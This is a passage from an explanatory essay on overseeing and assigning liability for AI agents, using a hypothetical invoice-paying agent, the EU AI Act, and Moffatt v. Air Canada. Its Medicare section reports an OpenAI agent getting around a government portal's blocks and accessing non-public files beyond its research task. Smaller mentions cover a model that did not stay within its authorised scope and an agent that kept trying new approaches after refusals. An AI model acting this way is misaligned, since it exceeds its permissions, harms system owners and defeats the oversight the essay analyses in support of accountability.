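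The company could also give the classifier the routine payments and leave the clerk only those that call for judgement, such as first payments to a new bank account and amounts above €10,000, plus a random sample of the rest. With 40 payments a day, she would have 12 minutes for each.

### A new model with the old permissions

Case (c) looks like the smallest change because the permissions and job description stay the same. Zheng and colleagues propose separating permission from capability, which keeps a more capable model from automatically receiving more freedom but doesn't guarantee that the old permissions suit the new model.

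ARC would require a new assessment because the agent's capabilities have changed. But its twelve scores cover things such as supervision, reach and data sensitivity, and none measures how often the agent is wrong. The upgraded agent could therefore get the same scores while making different mistakes. The company would learn more by running both models on old invoices with known correct answers.

An upgrade can also change how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation.

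Suppose the old model sent the clerk about 20 unclear invoices a day and the new one sends about five. The new model may be better at reading invoices, or it may be guessing more. To find out, the company can give the clerk the other 15 without the agent's answers, then compare her decisions with the agent's.

A newer model may also exceed its limits more often. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

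People also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience with it. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed.

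The interruptions suggest that these users are following the work. But the most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Someone who often corrects an agent's approach will not necessarily notice a dangerous command. Anthropic adds that experienced users may simply take on harder tasks, and that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review it before release. Once a payment has gone through, it may be too late for a review to help.

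The same study analysed 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's model, Claude, classified each action from its context. In manual checks, it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share with a person involved may be lower. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

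These averages are weak evidence about the invoice agent because nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where an agent may read or edit dozens of files before it does anything that matters. An invoice agent also reads many documents, but almost every task ends in a payment that is hard to undo.

Anthropic argues from its findings that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, and should instead ask whether people are able to monitor and intervene. The company benefits commercially from fewer approvals, but the testers' results support its view that a required click can add very little safety. The argument is weaker for a clerk who approves 40 large payments a day, because she has time to read each one.

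### Four ways to stop an agent

An instruction to "stop" can mean at least four different things:

- Pause: the agent suspends its work and keeps its place, so that it can continue later. Its permissions remain.
- Cancel: the agent abandons the task. Whatever it has already done stays done.
- Revoke access: an administrator withdraws the agent's password or key, so the payment system refuses its requests. Payments already at the bank continue.
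- Roll back: someone restores an earlier state, for example by undoing the agent's changes to the supplier file.

A pause is suitable when the clerk has a doubt and nothing is urgent. If wrong payments are going out, an administrator should first revoke the agent's access, because this works even if the agent does not respond to a pause. Rolling back the changes comes last, because an agent that still has access may make them again.

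Refusing one request does not stop an agent. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued with a different approach. The practitioner could not tell whether it was still within the limit. The clerk therefore needs a control that ends the task, as well as a button that rejects one payment.

Anthropic's Claude Code stops automatically and hands the session to a person after three denials in a row or 20 in total. If it is running without a screen where it can ask, the process ends. Trębacz and colleagues also end a run after repeated denials. For an invoice agent that works overnight, an automatic stop is useful only if it leaves the payments in an orderly state until morning.

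The faster an agent acts, the more damage it can do before anyone reacts. If it sends 4,000 payments evenly over eight hours, one leaves every 7.2 seconds, and about 83 go out in the ten minutes someone might take to notice a fault and stop it. When the clerk spent 72 seconds on each approval, at most 50 payments could leave in an hour, so her approval limited the rate even when her checking was poor. A company that replaces her with a classifier should set an explicit limit on the number and value of payments per hour, or the agent might send the whole day's payments within minutes.

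### Where it is safe to stop

Like a Level 4 car in a high-speed convoy, an agent between two connected steps may need to finish something before it stops. Suppose the invoice agent sends a batch of 400 payments and updates the company's accounts only when the whole batch is finished. If someone halts it after 250 payments, the accounts still show all 400 invoices as unpaid, so the next run pays 250 of them again. At an average of €1,200 per invoice, the halt causes €300,000 in duplicate payments.

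The company can prevent this by having the agent complete and record one payment at a time:

1. The agent writes in the accounts that it is about to pay an invoice, with a unique reference number.
2. It sends the payment to the bank with that number.
3. It records the bank's confirmation.

If the agent stops between the second and third steps, it finds an unfinished entry on its next run and checks that number with the bank before doing anything else. If the payment system also rejects a second order with the same number, a repeated attempt does no harm.

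A pause can then let the agent finish the payment in progress before it stops. The company should limit this delay, perhaps to ten seconds, after which separate software withdraws the agent's access. Otherwise, stopping the agent would depend on its cooperation.

The table gives safe stopping states for three kinds of action:

| Action | Unsafe place to stop | Safe stopping state | Remedy if the action was wrong |
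|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Sent to the bank but missing from the accounts | An unsent draft, or a payment with the bank's confirmation on record | Ask the bank or the recipient to return the money |
| Database change | Some of the connected records are new and others old | All of the connected changes made, or none of them | Restore the earlier values |
| Message to suppliers | Some suppliers have received it, and nobody knows which | An unsent draft, or a sent message with a list of recipients | Send a correction |

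Databases have the best tools for this. Most can group changes into a transaction and apply either all of them or none. If the agent stops halfway, the database discards the unfinished group. But a transaction in the company's database does not cover the bank's records, so payments also need the reference number.

Restoring old data can also erase good work. If the agent damages the supplier file at 3 p.m. and an administrator restores last night's copy, every correct entry colleagues made that day disappears. A log of the agent's own changes lets the administrator reverse only those. Even then, restoring a supplier's correct bank details does not bring back money the company has already sent to the wrong account.

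If the agent wrongly tells 60 suppliers that the company has rejected their invoices, the company can send all 60 a correction, but some may already have held back a delivery.

For payments and messages, the simplest protection is a waiting period. Safin and Balta put drafts and pending records one level below payments and final submissions on their scale of agency, because they are easy to undo. If the company holds every payment for two hours before release, the 83 wrong payments the agent prepared in ten minutes are still drafts when someone stops it, and the company can cancel them without losing money. The delay may matter for urgent invoices or early-payment discounts, and the company has to make sure somebody checks the queue within the two hours.

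## Who answers for what the agent did?

When a car's planner makes a mistake, the victim can usually sue one manufacturer for a defect anywhere in the vehicle. An AI agent's mistake can involve several companies, because different ones often train the model, build the agent and deploy it.

Suppose a supplier asks the invoice agent about a late payment, and the agent attaches another supplier's confidential price list to its reply. The first supplier uses the list to undercut the second, which loses a contract and €100,000 in profit. Five parties are involved:

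| Party | Who it is here | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the language model | How the model behaves in every product that uses it |
| Agent builder | The software firm that connected the model to email and payments | Tools, standing instructions and built-in checks |
| Deployer | The company that pays its invoices with the agent | Permissions, volume and whether a person approves |
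| User | The clerk | Individual approvals and corrections |
| Person harmed | The second supplier | Nothing |

A carmaker also buys parts from other firms, but it chooses them, tests them together and answers for the finished vehicle. With an agent, perhaps nobody has tested the combination. The developer might update the model on Monday so that it attaches helpful documents more often. On Tuesday the builder lets the agent search every folder it can open, and on Wednesday the company moves its price lists into one of those folders. Each change looks harmless, and the price lists would not leak without all three.

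### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, according to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*. A deployer uses the system in its work. The Act sets duties and fines, but leaves compensation to other laws, such as national contract law and the Product Liability Directive.

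The AI Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, which are either listed uses, including recruitment, exam grading and credit scoring, or AI safety components in regulated products such as lifts. After a change to the Act in July 2026, the duties apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to the safety components from 2 August 2028. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that lawmakers chose fixed dates instead of waiting for technical standards and guidance to be ready.

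Most agents are outside the high-risk class. Ranking job applicants is a listed use, but paying companies' invoices and fixing bugs in ordinary software are not. Even a listed use can be exempt if the system poses no significant risk and only does a narrow procedural job, such as sorting incoming documents by type. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people.

A learned planner in an approved vehicle is plainly relevant to safety, but under Article 2(2) most of the Act does not apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for vehicles. For now, vehicle approval law determines what the manufacturer of the updated car has to do.

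Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on them, disregard or reverse their output, and interrupt them so that they halt "in a safe state". For an agent, the safe state differs for each kind of action. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

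The Act does not require a person to approve every action, and it sets no minimum time for a review. But a recruiter with 7.2 seconds for each applicant, as the clerk had for each of 4,000 payments, could hardly oversee the system effectively.

### When a change counts as substantial

A conformity assessment checks that an AI system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a change to the system is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified high-risk system needs a new assessment, even if the same deployer keeps using it.

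Under the same article, if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. For example, the provider of a system that ranks job applicants could document that it will retrain the model every month for the same purpose, and release a new version only if error rates for men and women differ by less than two percentage points. Retraining within those limits would need no new assessment, but replacing the model with another developer's would probably need one, unless the provider had planned and assessed that change too.

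This arrangement is more precise than the one for vehicle updates, where the manufacturer judges each change as it comes up, but it works only if the announced limits cover the errors that matter. After a monthly retraining, the model could stay within the two-point limit and still start rejecting people with gaps in their employment. According to CERRE, the EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain, so companies still lack a settled answer for harder cases.

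According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer or another third party takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The wording in activeMind.legal's *Article 25* lets a contract allocate the duties differently after rebranding, but includes no such exception for a substantial modification. The original provider must normally cooperate with the new one, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

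Different rules apply to companies that modify a general-purpose model, such as the language model inside an agent. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not settle who is responsible after such a change. Commission guidelines treat the modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own invoices uses far less, so the original developer remains the model's provider.

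### Replacing a script under the Act

Suppose the invoice company also hires lorry drivers and uses a script to reject applicants without the right licence. People wrote all of the script's rules, so it is not an AI system under the Act. If the company replaces the script with a learned model that ranks applicants, the model is the company's first AI system, and it is classed as high-risk.

J3016 would treat the rule-based and learned planners alike, but under the AI Act, whether any of these duties exist can depend on whether the planner uses written rules or a learned model.

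The table shows the likely result of several changes made after the duties apply.

| Change | Effect under the Act | Who has the provider's duties |
|---|---|---|
| The company buys a ranking model sold for recruitment | New high-risk system | The vendor |
| The company develops its own ranking model | New high-risk system | The company, which is also the deployer |
| The company ranks applicants with a general office assistant | The new purpose makes the assistant high-risk | The company |
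| The vendor retrains its ranking model within the documented limits | No substantial modification | The vendor, as before |
| The company replaces the recruiter's review with a classifier | Probably a substantial modification, because it removes human oversight | The company |
| The company replaces its invoice script with an agent | Not high-risk | Nobody has high-risk duties |

The last row shows that the high-risk duties depend heavily on which uses are listed. They may not apply to an agent that moves millions of euros, yet all of them apply to a small employer's ranking tool. The EU chose the uses mainly for their effect on people's safety and fundamental rights. That priority is defensible, but it makes the high-risk class a poor guide to how much financial damage an agent can do.

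The Act generally covers a private company's existing high-risk system only if its design changes significantly after the duties begin. A ranking agent installed in early 2027 could therefore remain outside the rules until its owner replaces the model in 2028. This protects companies that bought systems before the rules applied, but also gives them a reason to delay improvements.

### Can a company blame the agent?

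After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could claim the discount within 90 days of buying his ticket. Another page on the website ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

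The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The airline would therefore have been responsible whether the chatbot was scripted or learned. The decision does not bind other courts. Moffatt claimed only against the airline, so the tribunal did not have to consider whether the firm that supplied the chatbot was also responsible.

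California has written a similar principle into law. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the price-list case went to court in California, the company could not avoid liability by arguing that the agent chose the attachment. It could still argue that it had no way to foresee the leak, that something else caused the loss, or that the builder was partly at fault. AB 316 does not specify how the developer, the builder and the deployer should share the cost.

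### Contracts and voluntary frameworks

Contracts often decide who bears the cost. Suppliers of software and AI models commonly make the customer responsible for checking the output, exclude liability for lost profits, and cap any other liability at the fees for the previous twelve months.

Suppose the invoice company pays the agent's builder €12,000 a year under such a cap. If the second supplier wins €100,000 from the company for breach of confidence, the company can recover at most €12,000 from the builder and must bear the other €88,000. If the contract also excludes this type of loss, the company recovers nothing.

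A contract binds only the parties to it, so the second supplier could also try to sue the builder or the developer directly. That may be difficult, because many legal systems restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, and only individuals can claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive. The company that deployed the agent is the easiest to sue, and under its contract it bears most of the cost.

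Large customers can negotiate better terms, such as notice before the builder changes the model, continued access to the old version for testing, and a higher liability cap for errors the builder knew about. A small firm that accepts standard terms online usually gets none of these.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools and permissions before using it, allocate responsibility among the people and firms involved, decide when a person must approve an action, and check that this approval still works. The framework is voluntary and does not change existing liability law.

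The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. Part of the initiative covers how to identify an agent and record whose authority it is acting under. In the price-list case, such records could show whether the company had allowed the agent to open that folder. NIST's standards are voluntary as well, although courts sometimes look to recognised standards when deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

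### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had trained the model, built the agent and given it the task, so the case had none of the difficulties that arise when several companies are involved. It was still unclear whether anyone was legally answerable.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it turned to the Medicare statistics portal and found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password.

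The portal blocked some of the agent's requests, but the agent got around the blocks, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It accessed information including aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

The documents and later reports show who told whom:

- 19 June, between about 4 and 5 a.m. in eastern Australia (still 18 June in Europe and the United States): the agent enters the portal.
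- By 12 August: OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of past training and evaluation runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, provides for security tips from the public.
- 11 September: the agency's staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: they confirm that the portal has a vulnerability.
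- About 19 September: the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of the incident.
- 24 September: Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public.

OpenAI took 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it, and the government took about nine more days to inform its own leaders. Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the company's delay, but he also wanted to know why government systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

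KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He accepted that the breach should not have happened and that the company's response was "not good enough". He said staff had thought of the incident as a technical matter and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He said the company would now notify those affected even before it fully understood an incident. It had also begun monitoring models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to tell the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

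OpenAI was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and Kwon supported mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Such an apology does not amount to accepting legal liability, and reports differ on whether OpenAI broke the law. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press story, calls it unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026) cites a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC that OpenAI had probably committed no offence. The federal police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

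Prosecution would likely be difficult, partly because computer crimes usually require a person who intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI's staff had asked for research on medical spending, and there is no sign that anyone there wanted the agent to break in. A rule like AB 316 would not solve this, since it concerns civil claims and not criminal intent.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. They include considering "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), which adds that the government did not release the review's findings. The government also plans a regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties. It intends to introduce the legislation in 2027, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach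 reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

Another recommendation concerns a "failure to prevent" offence. As Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* describes it, a company would commit the offence if a model it developed engaged in harmful activity and the company had not taken reasonable measures to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the break-in, but they would have to show what measures were reasonable, which is hard while industry practice changes every few months.

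According to Qubit, the AI researcher Toby Walsh argued that fines would not deter such rich companies and that their executives should face criminal liability. David Shoebridge of the Greens objected that the government had promised only to consider the toughest measures.

The planned reporting duty may matter more than the offence. Services Australia did not notice the break-in, and OpenAI found it only by searching its own records, so without that search there might have been nobody to hold responsible. HeadTopics reports that companies which report in time can expect some protection from penalties. That gives them a reason to look for incidents, but if the protection is too broad, a company could avoid penalties for a careless test by reporting the incident promptly. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that, for now, companies decide for themselves how, when and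 what to report.

### Who should pay?

One position is that the deployer should be liable. The invoice company chose to use an agent, gave it access to the folder and saved money on clerks. It knows its own business best, including which files are confidential. This rule is simple for the second supplier, who already knows whom to sue, and it is close to the result in Moffatt.

But the deployer cannot inspect or retrain the model, and may not learn that the developer has changed it. If the company tested the agent carefully in May and an unannounced update in June caused the leak, making the company pay would not have prevented it. The clerk could then become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, if her employer blames her for approving a message she had seconds to read.

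Another view is that the developer should be liable, because it can correct the behaviour in every product at once and has the best test data. This is clearly right in the Medicare incident, since OpenAI also chose the task and ran the agent. It is less clear when other firms build on the model. The developer did not know that the price lists were in that folder, and the same tendency to attach documents would be useful in a different office. A developer that had to pay for every customer's choices might refuse useful applications or charge careful customers for the mistakes of careless ones. If it has released the model's weights publicly, it can no longer correct the copies people have downloaded.

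The third position divides the cost by each party's ability to prevent the harm. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for putting the cost on whoever could avoid the accident most cheaply. Suppose the developer could cure the tendency by retraining for €2 million, while each deployer could prevent leaks by reorganising its folders for €500:

- With 5,000 deployers, the folders cost €2.5 million in total, so retraining is cheaper.
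- With 1,000 deployers, the folders cost €0.5 million, so the deployers should act.

The right answer therefore depends on how many customers have the same problem, and often only the developer knows that.

The main weakness of this approach is that the case is hard to prove. The second supplier would need logs from three companies, each with a reason to blame the other two, and experts could cost more than the €100,000 at stake. The law can spare the supplier this work by letting it claim the full amount from the deployer, which then recovers the other companies' shares from them.

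Suppose a court sets those shares at 50% for the deployer, 20% for the builder and 30% for the developer. The deployer should end up paying €50,000. With the builder's liability capped at €12,000, the deployer also bears the remaining €8,000 of the builder's €20,000 share. It therefore ends up paying €58,000, even if it recovers the developer's whole share.

The last of the three positions fits agents best, provided that the person harmed does not have to work out each party's share. It would also need limits on contract terms, at least where a developer or builder knew about an error and did not disclose it. Developers can reply that caps keep their prices low and that business customers agreed to them. That is a reasonable answer to a large company with its own lawyers, but a weaker one to a small firm that had no chance to negotiate.
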